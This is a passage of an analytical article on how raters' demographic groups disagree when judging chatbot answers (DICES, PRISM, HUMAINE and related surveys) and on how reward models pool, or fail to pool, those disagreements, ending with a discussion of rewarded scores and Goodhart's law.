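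To rule this out, researchers have to show every group the same answers, as the English experiment did with filmed consultations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had everyone in their main group of raters judge the same 350 conversations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed the same answers, in translation, to people in five countries. But *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and HUMAINE let people ask their own questions.

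| Project | Raters | Who chose the questions | Raters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (main set) | 104 in the US | Testers | 104 |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | The raters | 1 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK | The raters | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 in five countries | The researchers | About 5,000 |

PRISM and HUMAINE can show which chatbots a group prefers for its own purposes, but those preferences don't show whether two groups would disagree about the same answer.

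### Safety ratings of identical conversations

In the DICES conversations, testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last message, such as whether it incited hatred or contained misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". The researchers wanted ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 consisted of 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

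Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with ratings of a further 990 conversations by people in the US and India. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. About 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence in the US made Black raters more sensitive to the conversation.

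That is plausible, but the numbers alone are weak evidence. By a simple test, a gap that large between groups this small would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so about seven of 350 conversations would show one even if Black and White raters had identical views. The example is persuasive mainly because there was a good reason to expect the gap.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender on its own, but combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give a rating other than "safe", and East Asian women were less likely than White men to choose "unsafe". Some of what looks like an effect of South Asian ethnicity may be a difference between India and the US, because 93 of the 173 people recruited for the 990 conversations were in India and the statistical model did not include the rater's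 country.

Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, "safe" ratings fell by about 35% with each step up in age group, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age. The lynching conversation fits the text, since 67% of the oldest group called it unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

Some groups were very small, with ten Indigenous raters and seven in a category called "Other". Raters in the "Other" category were an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give a rating other than "safe", with an estimated 96% probability that the difference was real. But the category combined four Middle Eastern or North African people, one person who had chosen "Other" and two who had declined to state their ethnicity. They had no shared background that would explain a shared view, so the result probably reflects a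 few strict individuals.

Having each person rate more conversations doesn't solve this problem. Suppose some people call 20% of conversations unsafe and others 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between individuals. Even if ten people each rate thousands of conversations, their average has a standard error of about 6 points, and only adding more people would reduce it.

Having groups rate the same conversations also doesn't show whether they perceive different dangers or just use the questionnaire differently. On a 16-question form, a rater who ticks "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions would call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe, and a rater with a 2% error rate would do so for about 28%. A small difference in how carefully two groups read the questions could therefore look like a large difference in their views on safety.

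Ratings also differed by professional background. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of all 350, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

### Topics and rankings in PRISM

PRISM recorded much more about its raters, including their religion, education and stated values. In late 2023, each person had several conversations with AI models, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four of the 21 models answered the first message in each conversation, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

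Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether some groups raised particular topics more often. They found that 11% of the differences they estimated were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in the US asked more about abortion than people in any other region.

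The groups also ranked the models differently. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the US. These are the largest shifts for each model, so they overstate the typical difference. The order of the top ten models also varied greatly between random samples of 100 people, so rankings can change even without a difference between groups.

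Differences in what people discussed could explain part of the regional shifts. For example, Kirk and colleagues note that men might ask more about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. They reduced the problem by using equal numbers of open, value-related and controversial conversations from each person, but people could still discuss different subjects within each type. The subject clearly mattered, because Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

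Seven religious and seven non-religious participants happened to ask nearly the same question, whether God exists, and their preferences still differed. This shows that individuals disagree even when the question is fixed, but 14 people are too few to show that religion was the reason. Some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistent scoring, since PRISM raters sometimes gave near-identical exchanges very different scores.

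Even modest differences between groups can matter when one group chooses a model for everyone. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting samples of 100 people from the US select the model they rated highest. When all 100 were White, the average rating across the whole population tended to be higher than when the sample was representative, but non-White people were worse off.

### Age in HUMAINE

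HUMAINE, which Petrova and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, had far more raters. The researchers recruited people to fill 22 groups. The US and the UK each had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and the US had three political groups while the UK had five. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of the 28 models.

Both chatbots in a comparison received the same messages, but people in different groups judged different conversations.

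To estimate what each group preferred, the researchers calculated model A's advantage over model B for each rater:

advantage = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

Here θ is a model's overall strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. Suppose A leads B by 0.10 overall, but A's adjustments for a 60-year-old rater add up to 0.17 less than B's. A's advantage with this rater is then 0.10 − 0.17/√3, or about zero, so the rater should be about equally likely to choose either model.

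The calculation also uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's adjustments towards zero, especially where there is little data, so that a few odd ratings don't create a large group difference. Finally, the researchers weighted the groups by their share of the US and UK populations.

Raters' age made the most difference to how models ranked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

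The age groups agreed more than they disagreed, although Petrova and colleagues describe the differences between them as substantial. For comparison, two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average.

The paper reports a 95.6% probability that Gemini was the best model overall, but it doesn't discuss how uncertain the rank shifts are. Some of the average shift of 2.8 places is probably noise. With about 2,200 comparisons in a group, the average model appears in about 160, so its win rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points before any pooling. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so an error of that size could move one of them several places. Random errors also tend to increase the average shift, because moves up and down both add to it.

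The shift for age was about twice as large as the others, which is harder to explain by chance. There were fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each age estimate probably used more data and should have been less noisy.

The larger shift may still come from what people asked about rather than from a difference in taste. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations. If older people asked more about health and Gemini gave better health answers, older people would rank Gemini higher even if everyone had the same standards. Petrova and colleagues could test this by comparing age groups within a single subject, or by showing the same saved conversations to people of all ages.

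People aged 55 and over also declared more ties on how well the models performed the task than those aged 18 to 34 (39% compared with 32%). The researchers suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what AI should do. Older people could also be more cautious about naming a winner. The statistical model can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that everyone is equally ready to declare a tie on a given question.

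### Combinations of groups

The formula adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being older changes preferences in the same way for Black and White raters, or for Democrats and Republicans. The DICES results for South Asian and East Asian women are a reason to doubt such assumptions. Petrova and colleagues checked their assumption by looking at how often each combination of groups declared a tie.

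When US raters were grouped by both age and ethnicity, the interaction between the two traits, as opposed to their separate effects, accounted for 41.3% of the variation in tie rates between groups. For politics and ethnicity, the figure was 40.7%. The researchers call these interactions substantial, but the groups' average tie rates differed very little. The largest gap in the US between a group's tie rate and the rate predicted from the separate effects alone was 2.0 percentage points. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If about 11% of comparisons end in a tie, the tie rate has a standard error of 1.6 points for a group with 400 comparisons and 2.4 points for one with 170, the smallest number in the US.

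The largest departure in the UK was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity. Some of these combinations had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26, so one more tie would raise their tie rate by nearly 4 points. Combining all three characteristics would leave a median of only 105 comparisons per combination.

The test also covered only ties, so it can't show whether the additive formula is accurate for preferences. Two groups could declare ties equally often and still prefer different models.

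Searching many groups for differences also risks finding some by chance. With 28 models and 22 groups, there are 616 possible departures from a model's overall result. If none were real and the researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, about 31 would look significant. Partial pooling reduces this risk, but examples that researchers chose because they were striking may still be due to chance. Magistral's decline with raters' age is more convincing than most because it appeared in both countries.

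### How 1% can change a ranking

After a later round of HUMAINE, Prolific reported that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. This is compatible with the earlier emphasis on age because the two findings concern different things.

Prolific sorted people's choices into three styles. In about 42% of cases, people preferred the overall winner on almost every quality. In 41%, they preferred it on some qualities and rated the others as tied, and in 17%, they preferred the loser on at least one quality. People tended to repeat the same style across different comparisons, but their style was almost unrelated to their demographic group (Cramér's V was about 0.05, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association). Demographic group also predicted only about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments.

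Neither figure measures which model people preferred. A young person and an old person can each choose a model that wins on every quality, but choose different models.

Even if demographics did explain very little of people's preferences, they could still change a ranking. Suppose that one group prefers a certain model in 52% of its comparisons and an equally large group prefers it in 48%. Overall, the model wins 50%. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of individual choices is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's average is 0.02 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.02², or 0.0004. The share of the variance that group membership explains is:

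0.0004 / 0.25 = 0.0016 = 0.16%

Knowing someone's group would only raise the chance of correctly guessing that person's choice from 50% to 52%. But if six rival models had win rates between 49% and 51% in both groups, the first group would rank this model above all six, and the second would rank it below them.

By the same calculation, if one group preferred the model 55% of the time and the other 45%, group membership would explain 1% of the variance, even though a developer would consider that 10-point gap large.

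Prolific gives the same explanation for its own results. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. When many models are rated almost equally, slight differences in individual preferences can shift the rankings this much.

Prolific argues that judgement style matters much more than demographics, because a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. But that comparison is biased towards style, because Prolific works out a person's style from the same ratings that record their choice. If one style consists of choices people made based on communication, models that communicate well will naturally win more of them. A comparison by age can't be circular in this way because researchers know a person's age before that person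 chooses.

### Equal loadings and unequal scale use

Prolific also found that the five rating questions were related to each other in nearly the same way in every group. Each question has a *loading*, which measures how strongly its answers follow the factor the questions share. Loadings differed by less than 0.04 between groups, and Prolific concluded that the groups use the questions in the same way.

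Equal loadings correspond to metric invariance but don't establish scalar invariance, so people in different groups who perceive the same quality may still give different answers. For example, one group could need a clearer difference before it picks one answer over the other instead of declaring a tie, even if its responses to the five questions are correlated in the same way as other groups' responses. The higher tie rates among older people are a reason to suspect that they need a clearer difference.

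Equal loadings also don't show that the groups are judging the same thing. Suppose younger people base their general impression of a chatbot mainly on warmth, older people base theirs mainly on accuracy, and everyone answers all five questions from that impression. The loadings would be the same in both groups, even though "better" meant something different to each. To detect this, researchers could show both groups the same pairs of answers, with one answer warmer and the other more accurate.

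### Countries and languages

HUMAINE covers only two countries, both mainly English-speaking. Differences between countries with other languages, religions and politics could be larger. The seven-place shifts in PRISM seem to support this, but they are extremes, whereas HUMAINE's figure of 2.8 places for age is an average. PRISM's participants also all spoke English, so they may have had more in common with each other than their compatriots do.

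The survey by Zhang and colleagues is a better test because it used nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday questions in a local language and, for each one, chose between a default answer from a Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected to express different values. Most of the questions concerned either the contrast between secular and traditional values or the contrast between self-expression and "survival", which here means an emphasis on economic and physical security.

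The researchers gave each person a score from 0 to 1 on each contrast, where 0.5 meant balanced. In all five countries, the scores centred near 0.5 but varied widely between people. Knowing that someone is French or Indian would therefore be a poor guide to the answers they prefer.

The variation is probably smaller than it looks. About 14 of each person's 20 questions concerned these contrasts, so each score used about seven choices if the questions were evenly divided. If people chose at random among the three selected answers, about one in eight would score above 0.7 and another one in eight below 0.3. Zhang and colleagues contrast this variation with the uniformity of 21 AI models, but they averaged each model's score over all the questions, so chance affected those scores less.

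However, chance can't explain why almost all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values when answering in English. By the researchers' measure, this matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

This uniformity may also hide differences between groups of raters. When Zhang and colleagues took four ordinary answers from a model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model for four answers with diverse values, that average rose to 60%. Suppose a religious person and a secular person each ask two chatbots for help with grief, and both chatbots offer secular advice. The two people may choose the same answer because neither chatbot mentioned faith. Group differences in PRISM and HUMAINE may be small partly for this reason.

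They used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 questions. Ten people are too few to compare groups on a single question, but researchers can combine results across many questions on which every group saw the same answers. Because the answers were chosen for their contrasting values, they will probably produce larger differences between groups than ordinary answers would. The results would therefore be better evidence of what groups disagree about than of how often they disagree in daily use.

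People who share a language can disagree just as sharply. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined native Arabic speakers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how culturally appropriate AI answers were. In each of the 50 most disputed cases, at least one person gave a 1 and another gave a 5. These were the most disputed cases, so they don't show how common such disagreement is. But if a developer hires one Arabic speaker to represent the culture, another might give the opposite rating.

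The wording of the task also affects what a comparison between countries measures. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) gave people from different countries five versions of a reply, with the same meaning but different styles, and asked them to choose the most appropriate one for the culture they grew up in. This design keeps the content constant, but it asks about cultural norms rather than personal preferences. A person may know that a formal reply is customary and still prefer a casual one.

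## How many people's preferences become one reward

However much people disagree, a developer usually trains one reward model on all their choices. Suppose that 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A to answer B with a probability of 0.8, and the other 30% belong to a group that does so with a probability of 0.3. The probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

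The Bradley–Terry formula converts each probability into a reward gap, which is A's reward minus B's:

| Raters | Probability of preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Smaller group | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Everyone | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The pooled gap of 0.62 matches neither group's gap, 1.39 or −0.85. It also differs from their weighted average of 0.72, because pooling averages the probabilities before converting them to a gap, and the conversion is nonlinear.

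The pooled reward also favours A for everyone, including the people who mostly prefer B. Training can then turn a modest lead into near certainty, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, full training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). With a β of 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving A about 99.8% of the time, although 35% of choices favoured B.

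### How a mild majority defeats a strong minority

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

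When there are only two answers, the one with more votes wins, no matter how little its supporters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

Suppose that including the information makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each high-income student and 20 units more useful to each low-income student, and that 20% of students have low incomes. Including it then raises usefulness by an average of 3.2 units per student (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher.

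If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that because the comparisons would be the same in both cases, no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

The example assumes that people always choose the answer that suits them better. Real raters are less consistent when their preference is mild, which gives strong preferences some extra weight. If these students' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, about 58% of comparisons would favour leaving the information out. If including it made the answer only 0.4 units worse for high-income students, that share would fall to 48% and the answer mentioning the grant would win. This effect helps the minority only up to a point, because once its members choose the same answer almost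 every time, a stronger preference adds very little.

Ignoring the strength of preferences also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

With three or more answers, the majority can also lose. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
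|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A. Without C, which is nobody's favourite, A would have won. B may be a sensible compromise because nobody ranks it last. But if A's supporters cared much more about the choice than B's, A would still lose despite having both the majority and the higher average benefit.

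A's supporters could make A win by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise only to 50%, leaving A ahead with 60%. Paid annotators who see a few pairs each have little chance of organising this, but users who know that a company trains on their feedback might manage it.

Pooling does much less harm when disagreement is random. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the rewards rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences behave like noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this requirement because information about the grant divides students far more than other content does.

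### An audit of nine reward models

If pooling favours some people, reward models should agree with some groups more often than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, using PRISM, a dataset in which people asked chatbots questions and rated the answers. They paired the answers each person had rated and calculated an *agreement rate*, the share of pairs that a reward model ranked in the same order as the person. The gap for a characteristic such as religion is the highest group's agreement rate minus the lowest group's.

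The table shows these gaps for nine public reward models:

| Characteristic | Average gap, in percentage points | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 |
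| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

Comparing the highest and lowest groups exaggerates differences, especially when there are many small groups. If a reward model agreed equally well with everyone, and each group's measured rate had a standard error of 2 points, the expected gap would be 3.4 points with three groups and 6.2 with ten. The audit lists three genders and ten religious groups, so part of the contrast between the first and last rows probably comes from the difference in the number of groups. English proficiency has the second-largest average gap, but the differences were statistically significant for only four of the nine models. The differences by ethnicity were significant for all nine, but the test treats comparisons as independent even though each person supplied many of them.

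A low agreement rate also doesn't prove that a reward model fits a group's preferences poorly. People in different groups asked different questions, and some groups may have rated less consistently. If a reward model agrees with careful raters 70% of the time, and another group has the same preferences but reverses 10% of its choices by accident, the model will agree with that group 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

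Li and colleagues suspect that some regions and religions were overrepresented among the people who supplied the training data. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because developers rarely publish who their annotators were. Training data does seem to matter, since two reward models built on the same language model but trained on different preferences had religious gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues also report that larger models tended to be fairer, although the largest had the widest religious gap.

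In another test, they had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers averaged a reward of −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christian answers and −7.08 for Muslim ones. The answers were AI imitations of these groups, so a low score might reflect a clumsy stereotype rather than how the reward model would score what Muslims actually say.

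*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids both problems by keeping the answer the same and changing only the demographic detail in the user's prompt. One recent reward model gave systematically higher scores to identical answers when the prompt described a white or male person. This shows that the model's scores depend on whom the prompt describes, but it doesn't show whose preferences the model follows.

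Li and colleagues propose a repair called FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). It continues training the reward model on pairs of answers that represent different groups, and minimises:

(1 − λ) × average of (r1 − r2)² + λ × (distance from the original model)²

Here r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two answers. With λ at 0, the reward model could satisfy the formula by giving every answer the same score, while with λ at 1 the model wouldn't change.

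FaRM reduced the average gap across the nine characteristics from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. The second model's average score on four standard tests fell from 90.9 to 82.3, though Li and colleagues call the loss in performance slight. If these scores are percentages of correct choices, as is usual, its error rate nearly doubled. A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better agreement with any group, because a reward model that chose at random would agree equally badly with all of them. Li and colleagues do report better agreement for groups that had been poorly served, sometimes with worse agreement for others.

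The method also needs answers labelled by group, and it assumes that paired answers deserve equal rewards. If one answer in a pair contains a factual error, FaRM trains the reward model to give both answers the same reward despite the error.

### Training on different groups' feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a finished chatbot would change if different people had trained it, which an audit can't show. They used feedback from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five AI answers to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers came from a model without safety filters, and each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs had about three raters.

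Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85.3% of cases, but this figure includes differences as small as that between "agree" and "strongly agree". The abstract says men rated answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservatives had 1.27 times the odds of liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 1.44 times the odds of White participants.

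The researchers then trained seven language models, mostly with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model directly to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it relies on the same preference formula, so it has the same problem with pooling. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

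| Feedback compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness, which may be closer to how White liberals judge it. The researchers compared its judgments with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which doesn't rule this out. A model trained on Black participants' feedback might have learned a kind of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini doesn't detect. Those participants had also rated the original answers more highly, so their feedback may have changed the models less.

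How the researchers processed the ratings made a bigger difference. The next table shows the change in toxicity from before training, so a larger negative number is better:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
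| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority vote, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average, like a majority vote, gives each answer a single score and hides who disagreed. The benefit may therefore come from preserving degrees of toxicity rather than disagreement itself.

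The amount of data also varied. If raters agreed fully on about 15% of answers, the last row is based on only about 260 of the 1,761, so its poor result is weak evidence against consensus. The researchers converted five-point ratings to the shorter scales, so nobody answered on those scales directly, and the two-point version dropped neutral ratings.

The training method also affected the results. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for an alternative that turns each rating into a numerical reward.

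### Rewards that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a *distributional* reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Each answer has an average reward μ and a spread σ, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result into a probability. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about the answer, or that the standards they apply lead to different ratings.

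This method needs only ordinary comparisons and no information about raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, with no labels to distinguish the two halves. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in rewards in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the mixture, which indicated that the mixed data lacked information that had affected the raters' choices.

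They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, a cautious rule that penalises contested answers. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, with the cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
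| Distributional, fixed categories | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with the cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers added the cautious rule. That rule works well when raters object that an answer is dangerous. It would work badly for frank advice about contraception if some raters found the subject offensive, because the people who needed the advice might get a vaguer answer.

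A spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why. Comparisons alone may not determine its size, because a lead of 1 with a combined spread of 1 and a lead of 2 with a combined spread of 2 both predict that 84% of raters prefer A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels of each answer's quality, which means collecting more data.

*Group-specific* rewards require more information. The developer sorts raters by demographics, or by patterns in their choices, and fits a reward to each group. In the example at the start of this section, a chatbot that knew each user's group could give A to the larger group and B to the smaller one. Users would then get their preferred answer 77% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7), up from 65% when everyone gets A.

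That still fails 23% of the time, because people in the same group disagree. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Tailoring answers to a group also requires knowing or guessing which group a user belongs to, and a wrong guess could produce a worse answer than the pooled one.

*Individual* rewards avoid stereotyping people by group but need feedback from each user. Few users give enough for a separate reward model, so these methods describe each user's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. One user's reward might put a weight of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and another's might reverse them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL, one such framework, which can produce rewards for either individuals or subgroups. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy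 Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns the shared preferences from anonymous raters.

A handful of choices may still misrepresent what a person prefers. Someone who prefers brief answers 80% of the time would appear to prefer long ones in about 6% of sets of five comparisons. If they prefer brief answers only 60% of the time, that rises to 32%. *MixDPO* (2026) adds that methods for diverse preferences generally allow for differences in what people want but not in how strongly they want it. Even an accurate personal reward may be a bad guide if the user likes flattery.

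When everyone has to share one model, a developer can try to protect the group that it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a model to maximise:

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

This needs a reward for each group, and those rewards have to be comparable. Bradley–Terry rewards aren't, because they have no natural zero. The table applies the rule to the two groups from the start of this section, ignoring the penalty:

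| Choice of zero | Larger group's rewards for A and B | Smaller group's rewards for A and B | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0 to both groups | 1.39 and 0 | −0.85 and 0 | Always B |
| A and B average 0 in both groups | 0.69 and −0.69 | −0.42 and 0.42 | A half the time |
| A is worth 0 to both groups | 0 and −1.39 | 0 and 0.85 | Always A |

People make the same choices in every row. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to decide what counts as badly off, perhaps by measuring how far each group's score falls below the score it would give its best possible answer. Protecting the worst-off group can also give a lot of influence to a very small group, such as the seven DICES raters in the category "Other", whose low scores may come from a few strict people.

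### Measurement error and real disagreement

All these remedies assume that at least some disagreement is real. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have tools to tell which recorded choices are non-attitudes, with no preference behind them. A method that personalises rewards may therefore reproduce each user's errors. If someone with no preference between brief and long answers chooses at random five times, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of the choices will be the same kind. A personal reward model could treat this as a firm preference and keep favouring that kind of answer.

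Group rewards are less affected by random errors, but they can still reproduce errors that a whole group shares. If one group labels only insults as "toxic" and another also includes stereotypes, separate rewards will preserve that difference in definitions.

Other researchers object to treating disagreement as mere error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that it can also come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different values, so how developers combine choices determines which interpretations are kept. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a similar argument using posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. If a third of people consistently consider a post hateful and the rest consider it offensive, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive 74% of the time, and a program trained on that label gets no sign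 that anyone considered it hateful.

But the paper acknowledges that a two-to-one split could also mean that one annotator misread the post. If everyone held the same view and each annotator made a mistake 10% of the time, 27% of posts would still have a split vote. The paper's evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and the idea that its findings extend to reward models is a hypothesis.

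Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two explanations. If A wins 75% of comparisons because every rater independently picks it three times out of four, a person's two choices will match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If three quarters of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, each person's choices will match every time. Only the second pattern gives a developer good reason to fit different rewards to different people, provided the raters all understood the question the same way.

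## What happens when scores are rewarded

Once a developer has turned people's choices into a reward, training pushes the model to increase it. Health payers similarly pay hospitals for higher survey scores. Some imperfect scores remain good measures when they are rewarded, so the usual warning, *Goodhart's law*, is too strong as a general rule. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The model of a rating helps to show which scores are exceptions.

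### How pressure changes what a score means

In the model, a rating is perceived quality plus expectations, response style and random error. Suppose that the last three parts, the extras, are unrelated to quality, and that quality and the extras both follow a bell curve across hospitals. In the notation of the model, a formula from Gao and colleagues becomes:

expected quality = average quality + s × (rating − average rating)

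Here s is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and the extras have one of 8, s is 36 / (36 + 64), or 0.36. A hospital rated 10 points above average is then probably about 3.6 points better than average. The top-rated of 100 such hospitals would be about 25 points above average in rating and 9 in quality. A patient who expected its quality to match its rating would be disappointed, but it would still be the best hospital to pick.

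The problem is worse when hospitals react to how the payer chooses, because those that want the money can also change the extras. Suppose that hiring nurses raises a hospital's rating by 1 point for every $100,000, and that training staff to remind patients that they are being treated well raises it by 1 point for every $10,000. A manager who is paid for points will start with the reminders. Ratings will go up while care stays the same, and s will fall, because ratings will now also depend on how much each hospital spent on reminders.

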